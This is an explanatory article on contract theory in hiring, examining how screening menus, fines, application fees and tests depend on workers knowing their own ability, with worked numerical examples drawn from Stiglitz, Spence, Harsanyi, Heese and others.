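# Incentive compatibility in hiring when workers may not know their own ability

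## How hiring contracts rely on workers knowing their own ability

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies agreements between people who hold different information, and hiring is a standard case. Applicants differ in ability, and the employer cannot see the differences. If claiming higher ability brings higher pay, every applicant will claim it, so the employer cannot learn their ability by asking. The employer can, however, offer a choice of terms that more and less able applicants would rank differently, and infer their ability from what they choose. Economists call such an offer incentive compatible because each applicant does best by choosing the terms the employer meant them to choose.

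The method depends on applicants knowing their own ability, or at least knowing more about it than the employer does. Most theorists take this for granted, often in a single line near the start of a model.

### Hidden ability and hidden effort

An employer does not know how good a new worker is or how hard they will work once hired. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) treats the first as a problem of honesty, known as adverse selection, and the second as a problem of obedience, known as moral hazard. People need a reason to share what they know truthfully, and to make an effort when nobody can watch them.

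Bourlès (2023) explains the term "adverse selection" in the lecture notes *Theory of incentives*. A party who cannot tell people apart and treats them all alike ends up dealing mostly with those it would least like to deal with. An insurer who charges everyone a premium based on the average risk gives the best deal to customers with above-average risk, who cost the most. An employer who offers every applicant the same wage has the same problem if able applicants have better offers elsewhere.

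Economists call the characteristic that matters to the employer the worker's type. In what follows there are two types, able and less able.

### One menu and three constraints

Suppose that half the applicants for a sales job are able and half are less able. An able worker succeeds with probability 0.8, and a less able one with probability 0.4. The employer offers every applicant a choice between a fixed wage of 50 and a base of 20 plus a bonus of 60 for success. On the bonus contract, an able worker expects 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68, and a less able one expects 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44. If workers care only about expected pay, not risk, the able ones choose the bonus contract and the less able ones choose the fixed wage. The employer can then tell from each worker's choice whether that worker is able, without having to ask.

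This is a separating outcome. If everyone had made the same choice, it would have been pooling. Separation is useful for more than setting pay. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) shows that it can raise total output when the two types suit different jobs, because the employer can then place each worker where they produce more.

The self-selection constraint requires that each type of worker do at least as well with the contract meant for them as with any other on offer. Here, able workers expect 68 from the bonus contract and 50 from the fixed wage, while less able workers expect 44 from the bonus contract and 50 from the fixed wage, so the constraint holds for both. Different pay could violate it. If the fixed wage were 70, everyone would take it, including the able workers. If the bonus were 80, less able workers would expect 52 from the bonus contract, and everyone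 would choose that instead.

Workers can also turn down the contract, so the participation constraint requires that each of them expect at least as much from it as from their best alternative. If every applicant can earn 45 elsewhere, both types accept, because one gets 68 from the contract and the other gets 50.

The effort constraint requires that the worker prefer working hard to slacking after signing the contract. Suppose an able worker needs 12 in extra pay to make up for the burden of working hard, and that working hard raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. With a bonus of 60, that increase is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 to the worker, who therefore prefers to work hard. A bonus below 40 would be too small, because the increase would be worth less than 12. A fixed wage of any size fails the constraint because it pays the same whether or not the worker works hard. From here on, the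 examples assume that working hard is no burden, so only the choice of contract matters.

Getting workers to sort themselves can be expensive. Bourlès illustrates this with a wine merchant who sells to connoisseurs and to frugal buyers. If the merchant priced each bottle at the most its intended buyer would pay, the connoisseurs would buy the cheap bottle, which they value above its price. The merchant therefore has to leave them some gain on the good bottle, and also lowers the quality of the cheap one to make it less tempting. In hiring, the gain is extra pay. Suppose an able worker would do a task for 20, and a less able one, who finds it harder, would need 35. An employer who needs both and cannot tell them apart must pay each of them 35, which gives the able worker 15 more than they would have accepted. Economists call that 15 an information rent, the extra pay a worker gets because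 they know something the employer does not.

### The revelation principle

Besides offering the two-contract menu, the employer could haggle, auction the jobs, or offer forty contracts, and nobody could check every possible scheme. Economists call any set of rules that turns what people say or do into an outcome a mechanism. Under the revelation principle, a theorem from the 1970s, any outcome a mechanism can reach can also be reached by one in which people report their types and do best by reporting them truthfully. A theorist looking for the best possible scheme therefore needs to consider only the truthful ones.

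*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, contains a short proof that can be put in terms of hiring. Suppose an employer haggles with applicants, who have settled into the tactics that serve them best. Able applicants open by demanding 80 and end up with a bonus contract, while less able applicants open with 55 and end up with a fixed wage. The employer then replaces the haggling with a form that asks for the applicant's type, and gives anyone who writes "able" what a demand of 80 would have brought and anyone who writes "less able" what a demand of 55 would have brought. A less able applicant who lied on the form would get only what they could have had by demanding 80. They chose not to do that when haggling, so lying makes them no better off. The form therefore produces the same outcome as the haggling,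 and every applicant does best by answering honestly.

Myerson extends the argument to hidden effort. He imagines a mediator who collects honest reports, works out how each person would have lied and disobeyed under the original rules, and recommends the action they would have ended up taking. Nobody can gain by lying to the mediator, because the recommendation already accounts for any lie that would have helped them under the original rules.

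A worker who chooses from a menu of contracts makes this kind of report implicitly. In Bourlès's wine shop example, a buyer reveals that they are a connoisseur by the bottle they pick.

Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, using a strict standard under which telling the truth must be a person's best choice whatever anyone else does. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle a year later. Several economists then independently extended it to people who are unsure what others know and act on probabilities. They included Myerson (1977), in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, a working paper published in 1979, and Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*. The Academy also credits Holmström, Rosenthal, and Harris and Townsend. It notes that a truthful mechanism may have other equilibria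 besides the good one, and that the principle does not guarantee people will settle on the good one.

The proof starts from the message that a person of a given type sends. That message can vary with the type only if the sender knows their type. This matters for hiring because an applicant who cannot tell whether they are able cannot follow the tactic "demand 80 if able, 55 if not". They also cannot fill in the form truthfully, even if they want to.

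### Four states of self-knowledge

Suppose the two contracts stay the same and only workers' beliefs about themselves change. A worker who believes their chance of success is p expects 20 + 60p from the bonus contract, which exceeds the 50 from the other contract when p is above 0.5. The worker's true chance does not affect the choice. Kőszegi (2014), in *Behavioral Contract Theory*, a survey of economic models with psychologically realistic agents, likewise uses the believed probability in the worker's participation and effort constraints and the true probability in the employer's expected wage bill.

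With full self-knowledge, belief and truth coincide at 0.8 or 0.4, and the menu separates the types as before.

Workers with no self-knowledge know only what the employer knows, that half of all applicants are able. Each believes their own chance is 0.6, expects to earn 56, and takes the bonus contract, so the employer learns nothing from the choice. The less able half earn 44 on average, 6 less than the fixed wage they turned down, although their decision was sensible given what they knew. People applying for their first job may be close to this state. *Employee Screening* (Huang and Cappelli, 2006) mentions them when contrasting self-selection with interviews, tests and references, which do not require applicants to be aware of their own qualities.

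When workers only partly know their own ability, the contracts still sort them usefully, though imperfectly. Suppose each worker has a hint of their type, perhaps from school marks or a summer job, and the hint is right 80% of the time. A worker whose hint suggests high ability estimates their chance of success at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and one whose hint suggests low ability estimates it at 0.48. The first takes the bonus contract and the second takes the fixed wage, so four in five workers on the bonus contract are able.

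If the hint is right in only 70% of cases, the two beliefs become 0.68 and 0.52. Both are above 0.5, so everybody takes the bonus, and the employer learns nothing from their choices even though the workers do know something about their ability. Raising the fixed wage from 50 to 56 would move the dividing line to 0.6 and separate the workers again, with about seven in ten bonus-takers able. But to find that wage, the employer has to know how well applicants know themselves, which is difficult for an employer who offers the menu because they know so little about the applicants.

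Under partial self-knowledge, some workers are wrong about themselves, but beliefs are correct on average. Of all the workers who put their chance of success at 0.72, 72% succeed. Under mistaken self-knowledge, beliefs can be wrong even on average. Suppose that half of the less able workers believe their chance is 0.7 and that everyone else has it right. Workers who believe their chance is 0.7 expect the bonus contract to pay 62, but they get 44 on average, which is less than both the fixed wage of 50 and the 45 available elsewhere. The self-selection and participation constraints therefore both fail, although these workers believe that both hold. Workers can also lose money by underestimating themselves. An able worker who believes their chance is 0.45 takes the fixed wage and earns 18 less on average than under the bonus contract.

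In this population, able workers make up two thirds of those on the bonus contract. More generally, if a fraction a of the able and a fraction b of the less able believe their chance exceeds 0.5, the able make up a/(a + b) of the bonus-takers. When a and b are equal, the bonus-takers are no abler than applicants at large. When b is larger, an employer trying to attract able workers would have done better choosing applicants at random. The self-selection constraint sorts workers by confidence in their own ability, and it sorts them by ability only as far as the two agree.

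Workers' beliefs about their ability need not be exactly right. A less able worker who overestimates their ability, with a belief of 0.45, still chooses the contract the employer intended, as does an able worker who underestimates theirs, with a belief of 0.55. Errors do harm when they move a worker's belief across the cutoff between contracts, and the harm depends on where the employer has set that cutoff.

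How much a worker loses by misjudging their own ability also depends on the contract. Spence analyses menus, an idea he traces to Salop and Salop (1976), in which workers accept lower pay at the start in return for higher pay later if they prove productive. He explicitly assumes that individuals know their productivity in advance. A worker who claims productivity r but has productivity s receives w(r) at first and v(r, s) once the employer learns s. Spence chooses the two functions so that total pay is highest when r equals s.

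In one version of his contracts, there are two equal periods, no discounting and a lowest productivity of 80. A worker who produces 100 per period, and knows it, earns 70 in the first period and 130 in the second. A worker who produces 100 but believes it is 140 picks the contract that starts at 50, expects 230 in the second period, and gets about 147. That is far less than the worker expected, but total pay is still about 197 instead of 200, because second-period pay depends mostly on what the worker actually produces. The employer, however, mistakes the worker's productivity for 140 throughout the first period, so any training or placement decision made in that time rests on the wrong figure. Other contracts penalize the same error more heavily. In Joseph Stiglitz's 1975 model, for example, workers who overstate their ability are fined.

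### Redefining a type as a belief

Theorists can defend these models even when workers don't know their own ability, because the mathematics doesn't require a worker's type to be their ability. A type can be anything the worker knows, including what they believe about their ability.

The defence of assuming that workers know their own ability goes back to the origin of the concept of a "type". Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, analysed situations in which people are unsure about one another's aims, resources and knowledge. He defined a player's type as everything the player knows that the others may not, including the player's own beliefs, so players know their own type almost by definition. He removed anything that no player knows by having each player average over the possibilities before play begins, using their own subjective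 probabilities, and then use the average in the game.

A worker who cannot tell whether their chance of success is 0.8 or 0.4 settles on a single estimate, such as 0.6 or 0.7, and that estimate is their type. The constraints then hold again, because workers who put their chance above 0.5 expect to do best with the bonus contract, and those who put it below 0.5 expect to do best with the fixed wage. The revelation principle still applies, since everyone can truthfully report a belief.

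In most of his paper, Harsanyi assumes that the players' beliefs all derive from a single probability distribution, so people disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Full, partial and absent self-knowledge fit this assumption, but mistaken self-knowledge does not. For example, a worker may believe she has a 70% chance of succeeding when the employer knows that workers with that belief succeed 40% of the time. The two would still disagree after pooling all their evidence. Harsanyi extends the theory to such inconsistent beliefs, so the definition still applies.

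Under this defence, the mechanism elicits applicants' beliefs about their ability, but the employer wanted to learn the ability itself. Someone must establish separately how the two are related, because better contract drafting cannot reveal it. Kőszegi makes the general point that two people with the same beliefs and preferences choose alike from any menu, even if one of them is right and the other wrong. An able worker and a less able worker who both hold a belief of 0.7 will therefore sign the same contract, however many the employer offers, and the employer will be able to tell them apart only when the results come in.

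A menu of contracts can also separate people who do not differ in ability. Kőszegi gives an example, based on a model by Eliaz and Spiegler, in which two agents are equally likely to succeed and differ only in how optimistic they are. The principal (the party offering the contracts) would like to give them different terms but, as in standard screening models, has to give the more optimistic agent a kind of information rent.

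Workers who judge their own ability accurately can get worse terms because others misjudge theirs. In the population where half of the less able believe their chance of success is 0.7, bonus-takers succeed two times in three overall, while the able among them succeed four times in five. An employer who sets terms by the group's record will offer the able less than they would get if the employer could identify them. Kőszegi describes this as an externality that biased agents impose on rational ones, and notes that it becomes positive when biased agents are more profitable to deal with. Its size in a real labour market depends on how closely belief follows ability, which psychologists estimate by correlating people's self-ratings with their measured performance.

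## A fine for overstating one's ability

Stiglitz (1975), in *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, mainly asks whether a market economy spends too much or too little on finding out who is able. He also proposes a scheme in which workers sort themselves at no cost by declaring their ability and paying a fine if they turn out to have overstated it. The scheme requires workers to know their own ability, and the third of the six assumptions on which his basic results depend is that individuals have perfect information about their own abilities.

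### Two outcomes from one test

In the basic model, people work on an assembly line where nobody can see how much each one produces. Employers compete for workers, so each worker earns the average product of the group that employers place them in. Suppose able workers produce 2, less able workers produce 1, and there are equal numbers of each. A perfectly accurate test costs 0.7. The worker pays for it, and every employer sees the result.

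In one possible outcome, nobody takes the test and everyone earns the average, 1.5. An able worker who was the only one to take it would earn 2 but keep 1.3, less than 1.5, so nobody has a reason to take it.

In the other outcome, every able worker takes the test. Employers then know that anyone without a result is less able, and pay them 1. Able workers keep taking the test because it leaves them with 1.3, more than the 1 they would get by skipping it. Less able workers skip it because they know it would not raise their wage above 1.

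Both outcomes can persist at any test cost between 0.5 and 1. Everyone is worse off in the second, because the test adds nothing to output in this model. Each able worker still gains by taking it once the others do, since the test costs 0.7 and raises their wage by 1.

The second outcome depends on workers knowing which group they belong to. Suppose each has only a hint of their type, which is right 80% of the time. Workers with a favorable hint expect to earn 1.8 if they take the test, which leaves 1.1 after paying for it. One in five workers with an unfavorable hint is able, so competition raises the wage of people without a result to 1.2. Workers with a favorable hint now do better by skipping the test too, and everyone ends up earning 1.5. With these numbers, the hints have to be right at least 85% of the time for anyone to keep paying for the test. People are better off here knowing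 less about their own ability, but only because the test was a waste.

### Declaring one's ability under threat of a fine

Stiglitz shows that the waste disappears if employers can test workers on the job, whatever the test costs, provided that the test is perfectly accurate and workers know their own ability perfectly. The employer announces that it will test the people on a line only if the line's output differs from what their declarations imply. Ten workers who all declare themselves able should produce 20. If they produce 19, the employer tests all ten and fines whoever overstated their ability.

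A false claim raises a less able worker's pay from 1 to 2, so any fine above 1 makes it unprofitable. Such a fine makes the self-selection constraint hold. Nobody lies, so output always matches the declarations, the employer never has to impose the fine, and able workers keep the full 2.

Now suppose that a worker thinks they are able with probability p, and that the expected fine for a false claim is 5. Claiming to be able brings an extra 1 for certain and costs 5 with probability 1 − p. The claim is worth making only if 5(1 − p) is at most 1, so p must be at least 0.8.

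Suppose workers' beliefs are right on average. Of those who put their chance of being able at 0.7, seven in ten are able, but the whole group declares itself less able and earns 1. Those who put it at 0.9 declare themselves able, but one in ten is less able and ends up with 2 − 5 = −3, despite having made a reasonable claim in good faith. The employer cannot distinguish these workers from liars, so it fines both.

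The size of the fine also begins to matter. Among workers who know their type, a fine of 2 and a fine of 100 have the same effect, because nobody pays either. Among unsure workers, only those with p of at least 1 − 1/F will claim to be able when the fine is F. The cutoff is 0.5 for a fine of 2, 0.9 for a fine of 10 and 0.99 for a fine of 100. Stiglitz requires only that the fine be sufficiently high, which is harmless when everyone knows their ability. When they don't, a very high fine deters nearly all able workers from claiming to be able. It still doesn't deter a less able worker who is certain of being able, because that worker never expects to pay.

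Honest mistakes also bring back the cost of testing. If each of ten workers on a line is 90% likely to be able, all ten are able only about 35% of the time. The other 65% of the time, output falls short and the employer has to test the whole line. Stiglitz briefly acknowledges that imperfect self-knowledge and inaccurate tests, combined with risk aversion, limit what fines can do, and that somebody then has to pay for examinations.

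Few employers fine new recruits, but Stiglitz thinks a milder version is common: low starting pay that rises for those who prove themselves, as in Spence's contracts. Someone who could earn 1 elsewhere and takes 0.4 during a trial period has in effect paid a fine of 0.6 if the raise never comes. *A Sorting Model of Labor Contracts*, by Weiss and Wang, builds a fuller model of this kind, in which workers privately know their productivity and firms can test them. In their model, sorting alone is enough to produce high turnover among new recruits and pay that rises steeply with length of service. In a real firm, though, some of the recruits who leave may have joined without knowing their ability and learned about it during the trial.

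### Better informed on average

Elsewhere in the paper, Stiglitz gives a general account of self-selection that requires only that workers be better informed than the firm on average, not that they know their own ability perfectly. The employer offers two sets of rewards and penalties, chosen so that people with more of some characteristic do better on average under one set. Sorting improves as workers' information gets better and as the difference in rewards grows.

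This condition is more realistic, but it does not guarantee any sorting, and a larger fine can prevent it. Under the bonus contract, workers whose hints were right 70% of the time would never be sure enough to claim if the fine were 5. A fine of 3 lowers the cutoff to two thirds, which separates workers with good hints from those with bad ones.

Stiglitz illustrates the difference with schools. Suppose schools for abler students cost more, and every school can fail its students. If students knew their abilities perfectly, and nothing else interfered, each would apply to the right school and nobody would fail. Schools would still need the ability to fail students, because otherwise everyone would try for the best school. Among real students, he expects the demanding school to contain some less able people who are gambling on a pass and others who overestimate themselves. Some able students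 who are unsure of their ability and dislike risk end up in the easier school.

### Risk and the missing insurance

So far the test has added nothing to output, and it did no harm if doubtful workers avoided it. Stiglitz also considers cases where sorting workers raises output. When everyone earns 1.5 an hour, an able worker who produces 2 an hour works too little, and a less able worker who produces 1 works too much. He compares this to a wage tax on the able and a wage subsidy for the less able. With suitable taxes and a cheap enough test, finding out who is able could leave everybody better off.

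Workers who know nothing about their ability may still refuse the test, even if it is free and would raise their average earnings. Suppose a worker values an even chance of earning 2 or 1 no more than a certain 1.4, and sorting would add 0.05 to everyone's output. Taking the test then gives an even chance of earning 2.05 or 1.05, which averages 1.55 but is worth only about 1.45 to this worker. The worker therefore prefers the certain 1.5 from not taking it.

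Insurance against a bad result would solve the problem, since each worker could then be certain of getting close to 1.55. Nobody sells it, and Stiglitz writes that this is presumably because of moral hazard. An insured worker has less reason to do well.

Employers might do the testing instead. If a firm discovers that a worker paid 1.5 is able, it can gain up to 0.5, but only while it keeps the result secret. If it moves the worker to a harder job, rivals can infer the result and bid up the wage. No firm then recovers the cost of the test, even if firms are indifferent to risk.

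Whether voters in Stiglitz's model spend too much or too little on schools that both teach and grade also depends on whether they know their own ability. If they do, and the most common level of ability lies below the median, the majority votes for more than the amount that maximizes national output net of the cost of schooling, because better grading would raise the pay of everyone above the most common level and lower the pay of those below it. If most voters know nothing about their own ability, the majority votes for too little. Such a voter would choose the output-maximizing amount if they did not mind risk, so the shortfall appears to come from fear of a low grade.

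### Paying to apply

An application fee is a fine that every applicant pays in advance. Because the fee is the same for everyone, it cannot by itself separate able applicants from less able ones, but it can when the employer combines it with a test that able applicants are more likely to pass.

*The Welfare Cost of Signaling* (Yang and Harstad, *Games*, 2017) shows that an application fee can sort workers perfectly by ability even when the employer's test is poor. Suppose a worker of either type could produce 1.2 at home. The employer offers 1.7 to applicants who pass a test and 1.3 to those who fail, and the test classifies people correctly only 60% of the time. An able applicant expects 0.6 × 1.7 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1.54, and a less able one expects 1.46. With a fee of 0.3, able workers net 1.24 and apply, while less able workers would net 1.16 and stay at home. The fee wastes nothing because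 it goes to the employer, whereas effort spent on a useless qualification is lost to everyone.

Employers rarely charge such fees, and one proposed reason is that workers don't know their own ability perfectly. *Self selection in the labor market* (Guasch and Weiss, 1981) suggests that a positive fee may be impossible if such workers also dislike risk. An applicant who is unsure of passing takes a gamble by paying the fee, and the employer has to raise wages to compensate. In a later model, presented in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Wage—Productivity Gaps*, Guasch and Weiss (1982) find that when productivity within each ability group is normally distributed, workers who pass earn more than they produce. Under the same condition, those who fail earn less than they produce after paying the fee, so misjudging one's own ability can be costly.

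Yang and Harstad reply that risk aversion alone is normally not enough to rule out a fee, because the employer can set the two wages so close together that little depends on the test. They also object that the earlier model requires a surplus of able applicants and leaves unclear why a firm would test all of them or where the surplus ones go. They concede that an employer may prefer to take everyone on the same terms if applicants are very risk-averse and very likely to be able. Yang and Harstad (2016) add in their working paper, *Credible Signaling via Transfers, Job Application Fees*, that competition between employers can have the same effect when applicants are risk-averse.

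The reply addresses only half of the original argument, because Yang and Harstad's applicants may dislike risk but still know their own type. A worker who doesn't know their type, and thinks they are able with probability p, expects 1.46 + 0.08p before the fee. With a fee of 0.3, they apply if p is at least 0.5. But the most profitable fee in the model, 0.34 here, leaves able applicants with no gain, so even a worker who is 99% sure of being able doesn't apply. The employer could charge less and accept a lower profit.

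Bringing the two wages closer together, the remedy for risk aversion, makes the fee even harder to set. With wages of 1.51 and 1.49, the expected pay of the two types differs by only 0.004, and the fee must fall within a range of that width to attract one type and deter the other. An employer who slightly misjudges what applicants believe can therefore attract everyone or no one.

*Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2003) applies Guasch and Weiss's framework to data on US schoolteachers, whose certification tests were required by 43 states by 1999. An applicant who is indifferent to risk should take the test when the chance of passing, multiplied by the gain in pay from teaching, is at least the cost of the test in money and effort. Applicants who could earn more elsewhere therefore need to be more confident of passing. If teaching pays 50 and the test costs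 4, someone who could earn 40 elsewhere needs a 40% chance of passing, and someone who could earn 45 needs an 80% chance.

Angrist and Guryan found that the tests raised teachers' pay but not their quality, judged by measures such as the average admission-test scores at the colleges they attended. Their data do not record what applicants believed about their chances of passing. Good candidates may have stayed away because they doubted themselves or because they had better uses for their time.

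In an experiment in Ethiopia, Girum Abebe, Stefano Caria and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina paid people to apply, the opposite of charging a fee. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Should you make it easier for people to apply?* (2021), a small payment drew more talented applicants, apparently because applying was expensive, especially for the able. VoxDev's *Should we pay job applicants?* (2019), which summarises Caria's account, puts the improvement at about as large as that from doubling the wage. In that market a fee would probably have driven away the people the employer wanted, however well they knew their own ability. The result may not hold everywhere. He and Magnac (2020), in *Application Costs and Congestion in Matching Markets*, found that a low application cost reduced the number of applicants to be screened without harming the quality of matches.

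There is also a theoretical reason for caution when applicants know only their odds. In Pagnozzi and Piccolo's model in *Contracting with Endogenous Entry*, people decide whether to pay an entry fee knowing only how likely they are to turn out to have low costs, which in hiring would mean finding the work easy. In one of the model's two equilibria, a higher fee brings in more people with poor odds instead of keeping them out.

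The explanation is the information rent earned by entrants who turn out to have low costs. An employer who expects most entrants to have low costs designs the contract to leave them little rent. If people with worse odds enter, the employer offers a larger rent, which makes the higher fee worth paying. Pagnozzi and Piccolo argue that this equilibrium is the more robust one because it holds up better when people are unsure which equilibrium others expect. In *Recruitment and selection in organizations*, Alonso (2014) finds conditions under which an employer prefers applicants who are less certain how well they fit the job.

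### Tests set at the level a candidate claims

Most employers would rather reject an applicant who overstates their ability than fine them. *Selecting candidates* (Heese, 2022) shows that the threat of rejection can be enough to deter overstatement. In the model, an employer has one job to fill and can give each candidate one pass-or-fail test, whose difficulty it chooses. Every candidate wants the job equally, whatever their quality.

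Asking candidates how good they are is again useless on its own. Tests alone do better, and the best way to use them is to give candidates tests of different difficulty and hire the one who passes the hardest test. Combining reports with tests achieves the first-best allocation, the choice the employer would make if it knew everyone's quality. Each candidate reports a level of quality and takes a test set at exactly that level. The employer hires the person with the highest report among those who pass.

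Suppose three candidates have true levels of 60, 70 and 80. If all three report truthfully, they all pass the test and the candidate at 80 gets the job. The candidate at 70 could win only by reporting more than 80, but would then fail the test. Reporting less than the truth never helps either, because it makes the test easier but lowers the candidate's place in the ranking.

In Heese's model, candidates choose their reports based on their exact quality, which assumes that they know it precisely. The result is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose a candidate's true level is 80. If they believe it is 82, they report 82, fail, and lose the job to the candidate at 70. If they believe it is 75, they pass and still get the job. A slight overestimate therefore carries the same penalty as an outrageous lie, while a moderate underestimate may carry none.

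Candidates who realize that they are unsure of their ability will understate it to protect themselves. Suppose a candidate knows only that their level is equally likely to be anywhere between 75 and 85. They face one rival, who knows their own level exactly and is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100. Reporting 75 guarantees that the candidate passes the test, and it wins half the time. Reporting 80 beats the rival's report 60% of the time, but the candidate then fails the test half the time, so it wins only 30% of the time. The candidate therefore reports 75 and loses to a rival at 77, even though the candidate's own level is 80 on average, because the rival knows their own level.

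Noisy tests make the requirement stricter. Heese argues that the employer loses nothing by ignoring noise, because they can treat what the test measures as if it were the candidate's quality. That works well when the employer relies on tests alone, but under the combined scheme, candidates would have to know in advance how they would perform on the test in order to report truthfully.

### Workers who can find out

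In all these schemes, self-knowledge is a fixed trait. In *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Perception*, Balzer and Young (2025) let it depend on the contract. A person in their model can make an effort to perceive their type correctly, or skip the effort and perhaps get it wrong. They then act on their perception without question, so incentive compatibility applies to the type they perceive, as in Harsanyi's approach. The examples concern buyers, but the model also covers incentive contracts.

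People make the effort to learn their own ability if the benefit of choosing accurately outweighs that effort. A contract that treats everyone alike therefore gives nobody a reason to learn it. The incentive is strongest under crude terms that give the most able people as much as possible and the least able nothing.

In Stiglitz's scheme, a heavy fine scares off unsure workers, but it can also lead careless ones to check their ability. Suppose a worker is equally likely to be able or less able, but always assumes they are able unless they check. Checking, perhaps with a practice test, saves them from a false claim half the time, and each false claim costs them the fine less the extra 1 in pay. Checking is therefore worth 0.25 on average with a fine of 1.5, and 2 with a fine of 5. A worker for whom checking costs 1 would do it only under the heavier fine.

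This requires people to know that they are prone to error, even though they cannot see a particular error once they have made it. Balzer and Young call such people "meta-aware" and describe them as having two selves, a planner who decides whether to pay attention and an inattentive self who otherwise takes over. They cite evidence that biases respond to incentives, but accept that whether people weigh the benefits and drawbacks rationally is an empirical question. Someone who has never suspected that they overrate themselves would have no reason to check.

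An employer can sometimes correct for workers' errors instead of removing them. In an example adapted from Balzer and Young, a training place costs an employer 0.25 to provide, and its value to workers ranges evenly from 0 to 1 depending on their ability. Workers who do not think carefully perceive the square root of the true value, so they see a value of 0.25 as 0.5. If the employer charges 0.25, everyone whose true value is above about 0.06 signs up, which is far too many. If it charges 0.5, the workers who sign up are exactly those whose true value exceeds the cost.

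But workers whose true value lies between 0.25 and 0.5 now pay more than the place is worth to them. This gives workers a reason to think harder, and those who do will turn down places they ought to take. Balzer and Young call this problem over-attention. When careful thought takes a little effort, the employer may have to accept some inefficiency, either by letting workers make that effort or by changing the terms so that they don't.

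Correcting for errors in this way also requires the employer to know how workers' perceived ability relates to their actual ability, and the two must rise together. If, over some range, workers who think more highly of themselves are on average less able, an efficient contract may have to give them less than it gives more modest workers. They would then report less ability than they think they have to get the better terms, and Balzer and Young show that for some production costs no contract is efficient.

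## Contracts signed before the worker learns how hard the job is

Menus of contracts, fines and fees are meant to sort applicants by ability, so they work poorly when applicants are unsure of their own ability. An employer willing to hire everyone can profit from this uncertainty, because workers who sign before they learn how hard the job is may earn no information rent.

Suppose a job is worth 110 to an employer. The worker's time and strain, measured in money, cost 20 if the job comes easily to them and 60 if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. This cost is the worker's type. The worker's best alternative is worth 0, and the worker is risk-neutral.

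If workers know their cost, the employer must pay 60 to hire both types. It then makes a profit of 50, and low-cost workers keep a rent of 40. If it offered 20, it would hire only the low-cost half and average a profit of 45.

Workers who don't know their cost and cannot leave later will sign for 40, the cost they expect. The employer now makes 70. Half the workers end up 20 ahead and the other half 20 behind, so on average they gain nothing. Terstiege (2011), in *Randomization in Contracts with Endogenous Information*, describes the employer as taking the rent back in advance, for instance through a signing fee. Paying 60 for the job and charging 20 to sign would have the same effect here.

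Workers who have only partial information about their cost when they sign earn less rent than workers who know it exactly. Suppose each worker gets a hint about their cost that is right 70% of the time. Workers whose hint suggests a low cost expect a cost of 32, and the others expect 48, so the employer must pay 48 to hire everyone. The half with the lower expected cost then expect a rent of 16. The average rent is 8 per worker, compared with 20 when workers know their cost exactly. Workers earn no further rent for what they learn on the job.

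Eső and Szentes (2017), in *Dynamic contracting*, prove a general version. For any plan that the employer can carry out, the worker's rent is the same as if the employer could see the part of what the worker learns after signing that the worker could not have predicted beforehand. The employer still has fewer workable plans than one who could see this information, because workers must be willing to report what they learn. Eső and Szentes trace the idea to Baron and Besanko's 1984 work on regulating a monopoly.

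### When the worker can look before signing

Applicants usually have some time to think before accepting a job offer. Terstiege mentions a successful applicant who wants to talk to their family before confirming. The applicant could also use the time to ask former employees what the work is like, or to try some of it.

Suppose that finding out their cost takes an outlay of c. A worker who signs without looking at a price P expects P − 40. One who looks first signs only if their cost is 20, and so expects half of P − 20, less c. Signing without looking is at least as good when

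P − 40 ≥ (P − 20)/2 − c, which simplifies to P ≥ 60 − 2c.

When c is 4, the employer has to pay 52. The worker then expects to gain 12 without having learned anything. This part of the rent returns because the worker could find out how hard the job is before signing. As c approaches zero, the price rises back to 60. Once c reaches 10, the worker no longer gains by looking, and the price stays at 40 because workers won't sign for less.

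The employer could also let workers find out how hard the job is before they sign. A price of 28 would just cover the 4 each worker spends to find out, since half of those who do will sign and gain 8. But the employer would then hire only half the workers and make 41 on average, compared with 58 at a price of 52.

This line of work began with Crémer and Khalil (1992), *Gathering Information before Signing a Contract*. In their model, an agent can pay to learn the cost of the job before signing, and refuse the offer if it is too high. An agent who signs without paying learns the cost anyway before starting work. Crémer and Khalil show that the employer offers a contract under which the agent has no incentive to pay for the information before signing.

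Terstiege (2013), in *Precontractual Investigation and Sequential Screening*, explains the result with a thought experiment. Under any contract that leads workers to investigate their cost before signing, such as the one paying 28, workers could instead sign first, learn their cost for free, and then choose whether to do the job on those terms. They would make the same choices without spending 4 to investigate. The employer could therefore cut the pay to 20 and earn 45 instead of 41. In this example, the employer would earn even more by paying everyone 52.

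The employer in Crémer and Khalil's model can also vary the amount of work. When workers can easily find out how hard the job is before signing, the employer may ask those who would find it hard to do less than the efficient amount, much as the wine merchant lowers the quality of the cheap bottle.

The result is about one worker and one employer. Crémer and Khalil find that the employer gains by making several workers compete, even though it could already leave a single worker no better off than their alternative would. According to Terstiege, later work by Compte and Jehiel shows that an employer with several candidates may want them to investigate the job before signing, because that helps it find a suitable one.

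With a single worker, the employer's profit in the example is 50 + 2c for any c up to 10, so the employer benefits from making the job harder to investigate. Terstiege (2011) likewise concludes that when the information concerns an agent's skill at a task, the principal may want to hide some details of the task until after signing.

That paper also covers cases where the employer needs the information itself, and where getting it costs the worker the same before and after signing. If the employer always asks for it after signing, the worker loses nothing by getting it early. If the employer asks only some of the time, getting it early raises the worker's expected cost. For example, if the information costs 4 and the employer asks half the time, a worker who waits expects to spend 2, while one who gets it early spends 4. A contract that leaves the request to chance can therefore protect the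 employer's profit.

In *Gathering Information Before Signing a Contract*, Hoppe and Schmitz report an experiment in which 508 participants behaved roughly as these models predict. In some settings, agents could choose whether to become informed. Hoppe and Schmitz found theory a useful guide to the relative size of the offers and to the agents' decisions about gathering information.

### Learning in stages

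Most recruits know something about how a job will suit them and learn the rest by doing it. The standard model of such learning, in Courty and Li's *Sequential Screening* (2000), is about buyers rather than workers. When buyers sign a contract, they know only how likely they are to value the product highly, and they learn its actual value to them later. The seller sorts them twice, first by which contract they choose and then by whether they use it.

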